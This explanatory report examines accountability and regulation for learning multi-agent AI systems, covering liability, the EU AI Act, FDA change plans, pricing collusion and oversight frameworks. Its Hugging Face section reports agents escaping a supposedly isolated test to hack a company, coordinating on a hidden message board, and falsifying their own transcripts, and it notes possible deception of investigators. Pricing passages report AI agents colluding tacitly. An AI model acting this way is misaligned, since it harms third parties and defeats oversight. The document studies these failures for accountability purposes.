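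People also control the decision to deploy the machine. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but adds that a safer system may not have been available. Many systems do have a safer alternative, which is the same system with its learning frozen. An owner who lets the system keep learning because it performs better has also chosen the risk. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

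This leaves harms that happen even though everyone took reasonable care. If the alarm in the lift example cost $500, an owner who didn't install it would not be careless, because the expected loss is only $300. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the owner would still have to pay $10,000 to each victim. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but under strict liability an owner can owe compensation without deserving blame.

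Whether strict liability should apply to people who deploy AI agents is unsettled. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage the use of agents if owners have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses another proposal, to extend to AI agents the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, the airline tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost.

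Compensation closes only part of the responsibility gap. A company could pay every victim in full without ever having to explain why it ran its agents as it did. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit harmful events in multi-agent systems, distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

### The problem of many hands

It is often hard to decide who must answer for an outcome because too many people contributed to it. One company trains a model, another supplies its tools, a third sets up the agents, and a manager decides to use them. Bovens describes a similar situation in government, where many officials handle a policy and the people who shaped it may leave before anyone sees the results. Outsiders then struggle to tell who contributed what, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

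*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same problem under the European Union's AI Act. Control and knowledge are divided among the participants, so none of them sees the whole risk. Many companies that make tools for agents also fall outside the Act's main categories.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account. This avoids having to work out what each person did.
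- It can start with the person at the top, who answers for everything and then questions the people below.
- It can hold any member to account for the whole. Bovens considers this unfair in most cases, though it may suit a small body such as a cabinet.
- It can hold each person to account for their own contribution. This is the fairest method, but it depends on being able to trace the contributions.

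Tracing each agent's contribution would achieve little in the case of the ten agents that gradually overdrew their resource, because the causal scores were the same for every agent. Holding the company or its head of operations to account would work better, provided one company ran all ten.

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove when a group's decision leaves nobody individually responsible. In their model, a person is responsible for an outcome if at some point they could have prevented it, whatever the others did. Suppose a dean can approve a proposal, reject it, or leave it to a committee of three that votes by majority. No committee member can prevent either result alone, so none of them is responsible. The dean is responsible, because the dean could have approved or rejected the proposal instead of leaving it to the committee.

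The theorem covers decisions with two possible outcomes in which everyone knows what has happened so far. Under the theorem, such a procedure leaves no gap if and only if, however events unfold, one person at some point could have settled the outcome either way. A manager who can cap the agents' requests is in a similar position to the dean, and remains responsible for preventable harm even after letting the agents decide what to request.

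A person may be able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. If Bob has to draw one of two straws and cannot see which is short, he could have picked the other one, but it seems wrong to blame him. Naumov and Tao therefore hold a person responsible only if they also knew how to prevent the outcome. Used alone, this test would let managers escape responsibility by avoiding finding out what their agents do. The law is stricter because it also considers what people ought to know. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors ought to know about harm that results when staff use AI agents without approval, whether or not they actually do.

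Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove a broader result about groups of people and AI agents. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility among individuals:

- Nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to foresee the outcome allows.
- At least one participant bears a significant share.
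- The shares add up to the whole.

No method can meet all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and people and agents influence one another in a loop. Suppose, to simplify, that three participants could each foresee enough to bear a fifth of the responsibility. Together they could bear 60 percent, and nobody would bear the other 40 percent. Better records would not help if the agents remained just as autonomous.

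Accountability is still possible under the theorem, because a legal system can give up one of the conditions. Strict liability drops the limit based on foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga also point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several defendants liable together for a harm that it cannot divide among them.

### Treating the group as an agent

The philosopher Christian List suggests learning from how the law treats companies. In the interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), he says a group can itself be an agent if it represents its surroundings in some way, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space does not.

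Companies also show how to fill a responsibility gap, because a company can owe compensation even when no employee, manager or director is personally liable. List does not claim that all of this applies to AI. A court can take a company's assets, for example, but it is unclear how anyone would penalise an AI system.

The ten agents that overdraw a resource would probably fail List's test. Each pursues its own goal, but they have no goal as a group, and nothing in the group represents the resource as a whole. Agents that plan together and divide the work for a common purpose come closer to passing.

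Treating a swarm of agents as the responsible party could shield its owners. If a swarm with $10,000 in its account did $1 million of damage and the law treated it as a separate legal person, the victims would recover 1 percent of their losses and the owners would keep whatever the swarm had earned for them. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would have had a similar effect.

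The objection applies only if the swarm's liability replaces that of its owners. A law could instead require owners to pay into a fund for victims and keep them liable for anything the fund does not cover. But then the owners would pay for everything, and it is not obvious what calling the swarm an agent would add.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, makes a related criticism of a proposal by List. List wanted regulators to allow certain AI systems only if the systems could act morally or if someone had agreed to take responsibility for them. Da Silva considers the requirement for moral AI too demanding, and thinks the agreements could work only by applying rules about group responsibility that are justified independently of AI.

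### Linking an agent to its principal

To hold an owner to account, investigators first have to trace the agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acted for. Several kinds of record can help, but each is incomplete.

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not for whom. For example, the account that three departments shared did not show which of them the agent was working for.

A record of delegated authority shows what someone allowed the agent to do, such as spending up to $500 before Friday, but not whether that person had the right to allow it. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. The agent may also act for someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. The paper leaves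 open whether the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent should be responsible.

A cryptographic signature shows whether a record has changed since it was signed. It does not show that the record was true or complete to begin with, or that the recorded action caused the harm. *AUDITA* therefore adds a causal analysis to the identity and delegation records that other systems provide.

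Naming an owner for the whole system gives a forum someone to question even when no single agent was at fault. But that person may have been unable to prevent the harm, or may be unable to pay for it. Some systems may also have no overall owner. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where an agent can pick up strategies from thousands of others, each with its own developers and users. If that agent then causes harm, it may not be possible to trace the harm to any one person's choices.

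Blycha and colleagues propose an independent register that ties each agent to an identified legal person and records the limits of its authority. The register would make it easier to find the responsible party, but a forum would still have to judge what that party did.

Better records also reduce privacy. If an agent books medical appointments, a log that proves whom it acted for reveals who saw which doctor. Operators could store names separately from actions and release the names only to an authorised forum after an incident, but someone would have to guard the link between the two. Deleting logs after a month would protect privacy too, but would destroy the evidence of any harm that built up over a year.

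### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran experimental agents on a test of hacking skills, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

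The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct events in detail. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 took part in the attack. The investigators identified the agent that set up the main board and another that became a key coordinator, sending about 10 percent of all work assignments while it was active. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

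Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they happened. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The falsifications that METR found were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models METR found were involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled them deliberately.

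The agents were easy to link to an organisation because OpenAI ran all of them, but the investigation did not cover which people at OpenAI should answer for their conduct. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The two organisations excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The investigation therefore covered the agents' conduct thoroughly but left out most of the human decisions behind it.

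The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, although OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. OpenAI also ran its own investigation, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike and others, and published the results in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

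METR was only partly a forum in Bovens's sense. It could ask questions and publish a judgement only because OpenAI had invited it, and the only consequence it could impose was publicity. METR acknowledges that it was conscious it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

A court has more power. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI organisations and includes 100 placeholders for defendants the state has not yet identified. This is Bovens's first strategy, holding the organisation to account, though the placeholders allow the state to add others later.

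The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. People have replied to Matthias in the same way. The alleged fault lies in the decision to run the test, so the argument doesn't require anyone to have predicted what any agent would do.

The attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

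The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has explained. The complaint alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI has given a public account of the attack, but no court or other body that can impose formal penalties has yet ruled on that account or on the allegations.

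## Rules that approve learning in advance within limits

Courts and regulators usually act after a system has learned something harmful, but some regulators also decide in advance what a system may learn. The developer states what may change, which tests a new version must pass, and when to restore the old version. The regulator reviews these terms along with the original product, and later changes that stay within them need no new approval.

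Suppose a program finds 90 percent of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of chest X-rays and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the healthy ones. Its developer gets approval to retrain it every three months, provided that each new version does at least as well on both measures. The developer must also restore the previous version if hospitals report a detection rate below 88 percent. Under this plan, the developer can immediately release a version that finds 92 percent with 4 percent false alarms, but not one that finds 95 percent with 8 percent false alarms, even though some hospitals might prefer it. A version that also looks for pneumonia needs a new application, because the approval covers only the kinds of improvement that someone foresaw when writing the plan.

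### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls such a document a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA can require a plan to include performance requirements for the changes and a duty to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

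Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact. The second part covers the data for retraining, the retraining itself, the tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for updating devices in use. If a new version fails a test, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

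The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance explains how the FDA reviews plans in each of its main routes to market, and when a change still needs a new submission. The FDA's December 2024 version is labeled "nonbinding recommendations". Guidance of this kind tells manufacturers how the agency expects to apply the statute, which has legal force.

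The FDA accepted such plans before the statute existed. In February 2020 it authorised AI software that guides users through a heart ultrasound, and the manufacturer's application included a plan for later changes.

A plan can allow a device to adapt separately in each hospital, so copies of one approved product may come to behave differently. The manufacturer tests each new version itself. The FDA judges the method in advance but does not check every resulting version before patients are exposed to it.

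### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. If the system is substantially modified, it legally counts as a new system and needs another assessment. Recital 128 of the Act gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a modification.

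Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because changes beyond those limits could create new risks.

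The boundary is hard to draw in ordinary cases. One of CERRE's examples is a hiring tool that an employer retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the tool may become slightly less accurate for some demographic groups. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. Whether either change is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers can therefore define a broad range of changes at the start and pay for more testing, or define a narrow one and risk repeating the assessment later.

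Small changes can also add up. Suppose a provider may release any update that lowers accuracy for a group by less than 1 point, and each monthly update lowers it by 0.4 points. Every update passes because the baseline moves with each release, but after a year the group has lost 4.8 points. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to the compliance burden. It otherwise recommends keeping routine updates outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to the series that includes CERRE's paper, although CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

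The exception fits general-purpose agents poorly. An assistant that can write letters, search files and use other software has usually not had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved range to compare it with. CERRE points out that this kind of agent might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, without anyone deciding to use it for that.

Three other articles matter for systems that learn:

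- Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A lending system that learns only from the loans it granted, for example, never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.
- Article 12 requires automatic logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Other provisions require providers and users to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for harm that builds up slowly.
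- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It also requires that they remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of those three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start.

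| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025, with further bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 43(4), the exception for systems that learn | 2 August 2026, but with little to apply to yet |
| Logs, human oversight and feedback loops, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
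| The same duties, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The exception in Article 43(4) has little practical effect until the requirements that a conformity assessment checks begin to apply. The Omnibus postponed those requirements but neither amended nor postponed Article 43(4) itself.

The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers the provider's quality management.

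Some learning systems may escape the duties for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Neither this rule nor its explanatory recital specifies whether learning counts as a change in design. A bank that installed a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could argue that the design is the learning method, which stays the same even if the system's decisions change completely.

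### Trading algorithms and the kill function

The EU has regulated automated trading in detail since January 2018, under MiFID II, its main securities directive, and Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The algorithm then starts within preset limits on, for example, the number of instruments it trades and the size of its orders. The firm records the nature of every material change to the software, when it happened, who made it and who approved it.

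Once the algorithm is live, the firm monitors it in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and trader are responsible for each one. A kill function is faster than a conformity assessment, but it can't undo completed trades, and other firms' algorithms keep trading and may react to the sudden withdrawal of orders.

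The drafters were mainly thinking of updates that people make. The regulation does not define how much an algorithm may learn by itself before that counts as a substantial update. A firm might therefore keep a perfect record of its programmers' changes while learning changed the algorithm's behaviour much more than they did.

MiFID II also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when a price moves sharply in a short time. An exchange can enforce this limit on the joint outcome because every order in its market passes through its systems. But the limit detects only harm that appears as a sharp price movement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that learn by reinforcement. Without any agreement or communication, the traders came to earn more than they would have under competition. In some markets they learned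 strategies that punished anyone who traded too aggressively. In others, a shared flaw in how they learned led them to give up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses. Neither pattern involves a crash or a faulty order, so neither would trigger a halt or a kill function designed for those.

### When every system stays within its approved range

Suppose that each of the ten agents sharing 100 units has approval to ask for between 6 and 12. If all of them learn to ask for 12, they comply fully and take 120 together. Individual limits guarantee a joint limit only if the worst combination they allow is acceptable:

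$$\max_{a_1 \in R_1,\,\dots,\,a_N \in R_N} H(a_1, \dots, a_N) \le h$$

Here $R_i$ is the approved range of agent $i$, $H$ is the harm that the joint action causes, and $h$ is the most harm the regulator will accept. A cap of 10 units per agent meets this condition, but it also blocks some safe requests. For example, if one agent needed 16 units on a day when the others needed only 8 each, the total of 88 would be safe, but the cap would block the 16-unit request.

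The regulator also has to know $H$, which is easy when the harm is the sum of ten requests and hard in most other cases. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own approval. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C watches patients on the ward and sets tighter alarm thresholds for those A classes as high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

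The vendor of A then releases an update, covered by a change plan the vendor declared in advance, that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose a patient whom the old version would have rated high-risk now gets a lower rating. The new rating may be correct, but C's vendor chose the alarm thresholds for the old version's ratings. C now raises an alarm only when the patient's vital signs are worse, so it may miss a decline it would have caught before, even though nobody has changed C. Under the Act, this might not count as a substantial modification of any of the four systems.

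Article 72 of the Act, on monitoring after release, requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. But the vendor of A may not know that C exists. The hospital knows about all four systems, so it is in the best position to test them together before it accepts an update to one.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

In the hospital, one organisation can at least see the whole chain. Competing sellers are meant to be separate, and competition law generally forbids them to agree on prices.

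Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known early experiment. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each could see the latest prices and its own profit, and neither could send messages. The measure of the outcome was

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit the sellers reached, $\pi^N$ is their profit under competition and $\pi^M$ is their profit if they set prices as one firm. The programs reached a $\Delta$ of about 0.85, so they gained most of what a cartel would have. With four sellers it was still 0.56. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

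In the main version, a unit cost 1 to make, competitors would have charged about 1.5, and a single owner would have charged about 1.9. A regulator that approved any price between 1.4 and 2 would have allowed both of those prices. A cap at 1.5 would have worked, but only because the experimenters knew the costs and the demand. Testing one program against a rival with a fixed price would also have missed the problem, because such a rival never lowers its price in response to a price cut or raises it again afterward.

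This experiment alone was a weak reason to worry about real markets, because learning took roughly 850,000 rounds, or more than 2,000 years if prices change once a day. Later work has weakened that objection. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from abrupt changes in their pricing. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4, now an old model, reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Prices were lower, though still high, when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival increases sales.

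A regulator that approved only algorithms without threats could still see prices close to a monopoly's, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, presented in 2025. In their example, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. This is a reasonable property to want, and it doesn't involve punishing rivals. If a second seller then picks the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm, the market reaches near-monopoly prices. Each seller is only pursuing its own profit, so an inspector who examined either algorithm would find nothing wrong with it.

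Recent law has mostly dealt with competitors that use the same software or pool their data. In August 2025, a US appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would let it train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations.

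These measures limit what goes into an algorithm, which a firm can control and an inspector can check. They would not affect the programs in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which shared no software and used only prices that any customer could see.

### A bank's lending agents

Harm can also build up among agents that belong to one company. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, simulated 200 automated lending components. The applicants came from two groups that were equally creditworthy, but one group had short credit records, so the components' estimates for its members were less certain. Each component subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

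$$\text{score} = \text{estimate} - \lambda s$$

where $s$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is how cautious the component is. The uncertainty was 0.30 for people with long records and 0.65 for people with short ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, two equally good applicants differ by 0.105 points on average. With $\lambda$ at 1, they differ by 0.35.

The local check tested whether a component gave the same decision to applicants with the same score in the same context. Every component always passed. But they all became more cautious in response to a shared signal about the bank's losses, and the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When a controller monitored the overall gap, reduced the authority of a tenth of the components whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, and corrected the rest, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

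This proves that passing one kind of local check does not guarantee a fair overall result. It is weaker evidence about groups of components, because each component treated people with short records worse on its own. A check that compared approval rates between groups of applicants would have caught the problem in each component. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the example concerns shared signals and unequal data rather than strategic behaviour. The growth in caution was also built into the set-up, since each update came from a distribution with a positive average. The controller also received the true gap immediately, which a bank with incomplete information about its applicants would not.

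Agents' decisions can cause harm in combination even when each agent stays within its limit. Suppose a bank requires applicants to pass separate checks for fraud, affordability and credit, each run by a different agent. Each check passes 95 percent of one group and 92 percent of the other, a gap of 3 percentage points, which is within the bank's limit of 5. If the checks are independent, 86 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second pass all three, a gap of 8 points. Reviewing each agent's approval rates separately would not reveal this larger gap.

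De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose controls for the whole population of agents. The bank would write down its limits on joint outcomes, monitor them, and give each agent a level of authority, ranging from human review of every output to audits only afterwards. An agent could move up only with formal human approval. A breach, or drift in the population as a whole, could move it down at once, and more serious cases would lead to isolation or shutdown. After incidents, the bank would revise the rules and test the changes. Staff who oversee the agents would regularly practise making the decisions themselves. Unlike the range approved in an FDA plan, an agent's approved range can shrink in response to what other agents do.

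The other evidence is a simulation in which the mix of decisions changed before forbidden actions became common. A monitor that compared the mix with a fixed baseline gave a median of 65 steps' warning, while one that counted only forbidden actions gave 12. The simulation was designed to produce this order of events, so the result does not show how often real failures give such early signs. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the whole design as a proposal to test, and note that a bank evaluating its own controls has an incentive to find that they work.

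### Who can enforce a limit on the joint outcome

The case for joint limits is that people are affected by the agents' joint outcome. It doesn't help a rejected applicant that each of three agents stayed within its range. Some law already considers joint outcomes. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that under US fair-lending law a lender's risk can depend on the discriminatory effects of its lending as a whole, although a federal regulator proposed in November 2025 to stop applying that test under the main credit-discrimination statute.

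The objection is that a firm can't be expected to guarantee what it neither sees nor controls. This is a weak objection for the bank, which runs all the agents, holds all the records and can change any of the three checks. It is much stronger for a petrol station. The station can see its rivals' prices but not their costs, so it doesn't know whether the local price is too high, and asking rivals about their costs could break competition law. It also couldn't correct the price alone. If it charged less, its rivals might respond as the program in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues did, or keep their prices and sell less.

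No single seller can promise what average margins in a local market will be, so a regulator could measure them itself and ask sellers only for things they can do. Its approval of a pricing algorithm might require that, if average margins rise above a set level, every seller in the market either restore an earlier version or stop its algorithm from learning for a month. Sellers could commit to switching versions within a day. The regulator would need timely data on costs as well as prices. It would also make mistakes, since margins can rise because wholesale prices have fallen, and a seller that had done nothing unusual would then lose the benefit of its algorithm's learning along with the others.

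Some experimental evidence supports using an outside enforcer. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues had language models run competing firms that chose how much to produce. Without controls, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. A written ban in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed penalties under published rules, severe collusion fell to about 6 percent of runs. The program had access to every firm's production figures, whereas a real regulator would have to get them from the firms and might receive them after the algorithms had changed again.

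## A simulated test of detection, attribution and correction together

Researchers mostly test monitoring, attribution and correction separately. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey on teams of language models, notes that studies usually check whether a method finds the right agent or step, but seldom whether the result is reliable enough to guide a correction. An overseer needs the parts to work together, because an early alarm helps little if the correction then goes to the wrong agent. Alqithami combined all three in the Adaptive Accountability Framework and tested it on simulated groups of learning agents.

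### From a log entry to a correction

At every step, each agent adds a 40-byte record to a shared log. The record holds the time, the agent's identity, its reward, and short fingerprints of what it observed and what it did. A fingerprint, or hash, is a string of characters that a program computes from data, and any change to the data changes it completely. Every 256 steps the system combines the fingerprints and signs the result, so any later edit would be detectable.

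Nobody should be able to work out an action from its fingerprint. To protect privacy, Alqithami recommends deleting the raw data once the fingerprints are in the log. An investigator could then check someone's account of what agent 7 did, but could not learn what it did from the log alone.

To find links between events, the program next runs a Granger test between each new event and eight recent ones that could have influenced it, and draws a link if the result is strong enough. These links are not necessarily causal. Alqithami offers a proof that false links stay rare, but it mistakenly treats the sum of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … as 1, when the sum grows without limit.

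The links form chains that lead from agents' actions to a harmful event $e$. Agent $i$'s responsibility for the event is

$$\rho_i(e) = \frac{\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_i(e)} 0.8^{|p|}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_j(e)} 0.8^{|p|}}$$

where $\mathcal{P}_i(e)$ is the set of chains that start with an action by agent $i$, and $|p|$ is the number of links in a chain. Suppose agent 7's action leads directly to the event, while agent 3 is connected to it by three chains of two links each. Agent 7's total is 0.8 and agent 3's is 3 × 0.64 = 1.92, so agent 3 gets 71 percent of the responsibility. Shorter chains count for more, but an agent with many indirect connections can still outrank the one that acted directly.

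Alqithami calls these scores Shapley-style, and part of the paper defines responsibility by the Shapley formula. The formula for the chains is different because it doesn't include a comparison with what would have happened without the agent. The scores for an event also add up to 1, so the program will rank the agents even when they all contributed equally to a gradual overdraft.

Alarms come from a separate calculation. For each norm, the program tracks a number, such as how unequal the agents' rewards are or how far a queue exceeds its capacity, and applies a CUSUM to it. The operator sets a target false-alarm rate, such as 5 percent. The program raises the alarm threshold when alarms come more often than that and lowers it when they come less often. However, it counts true alarms as well as false ones, so it would also raise the threshold during a long violation. Alarms would then become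 rarer while the harm continued, which is also a weakness of a moving baseline.

When an alarm sounds, the program adds up each agent's scores over the last 25 steps and corrects the agents with the highest totals. It has three kinds of correction:

- A penalty lowers an agent's reward for the next 25 steps, in proportion to its score.
- A policy patch is for an agent that has received two penalties within 100 seconds. It adds a small neural network to the agent's policy that blocks choices that would break the norm, much like a shield.
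- A link limit weakens the connection between two agents that seem to be colluding. If each has a score of 0.5, the connection loses a quarter of its strength.

If three separate alarms sound within 300 seconds, the system stops all agents from learning and shows a human operator a map of the suspected causes. The freeze ends automatically once the rate of violations falls below its average over the past seven days. After a week with many violations that average would be high, so learning could resume while violations were still common.

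### A ceiling on violations

Alqithami's main theorem concerns the penalties. It states that if they are large enough, the share of steps with a violation will in the long run be no higher than

$$\eta^* = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate, $H$ is the number of steps a penalty lasts, $\lambda$ is the penalty per step, and $g$ is the most that hostile agents can expect to gain per step. The theorem requires $\lambda H > g$.

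With $\alpha = 0.05$, $H = 25$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $g = 1$, the ceiling is 1.25/(5 − 1), so at most about 31 percent of steps would involve a violation. If $g$ is 4, the requirement still holds, but the ceiling rises to 1.25, and the theorem guarantees nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

The requirement also compares the penalty and the gain over different periods. A penalty of 0.2 a step totals 5 over 25 steps, but an agent that gains 1 a step gets 25 over the same period, so it still benefits from continuing. The penalty outweighs the gain only if $\lambda$ is greater than $g$. Alqithami assumes this elsewhere in the paper, but the theorem's condition is much weaker.

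The formula also doesn't measure how often the detector notices real violations. The ceiling falls to zero as $\alpha$ does, but the easiest way to avoid all false alarms is to switch the detector off, which would stop no violations. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that violations do not build up between alarms. That assumption is a large part of what the proof needs to show, so the proof does not establish the ceiling.

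Another assumption is that the agents' learning slows down over time:

$$\lVert \pi_{i,t+1} - \pi_{i,t} \rVert_1 \le \kappa\, t^{-\xi}, \qquad \xi > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The left side measures how much agent $i$'s policy changes at step $t$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. If $\xi$ is 1, the most an agent may change at step 1,000 is a tenth of the most it may change at step 100. Alqithami writes that this bound keeps the total change finite, but it guarantees that only if $\xi$ is greater than 1.

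More importantly, the assumption leaves out agents that never stop adapting, which are the hardest to oversee. An agent that runs on a language model can change abruptly at any time. In Vaid's experiments, reading one accepted cheat was enough to cause such a change.

Alqithami also describes the penalties as a kind of potential-based reward shaping that removes harmful equilibria. Potential-based shaping cannot remove them, so the penalties are ordinary fines.

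### 87,480 simulated runs

The simulations used two games, one about sharing a resource and one about a collaborative task. In the resource game, agents request shares of a 100-unit supply. If the requests total more than 100, a scheduler divides the supply among the agents. Each agent earns its own allocation plus 0.3 times the group's average allocation, minus a fine if it takes too much.

Alqithami compared nine methods: the full framework, four reduced versions of it, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method) with no oversight of the agents, two variants called Constrained PPO and Fair PPO, and a fixed clamp that prevented any agent from taking too much. Each method had 30 runs in each of 324 combinations of settings, for a total of 87,480 runs. The settings included the game, the number of agents, what they could observe and how many of them were faulty.

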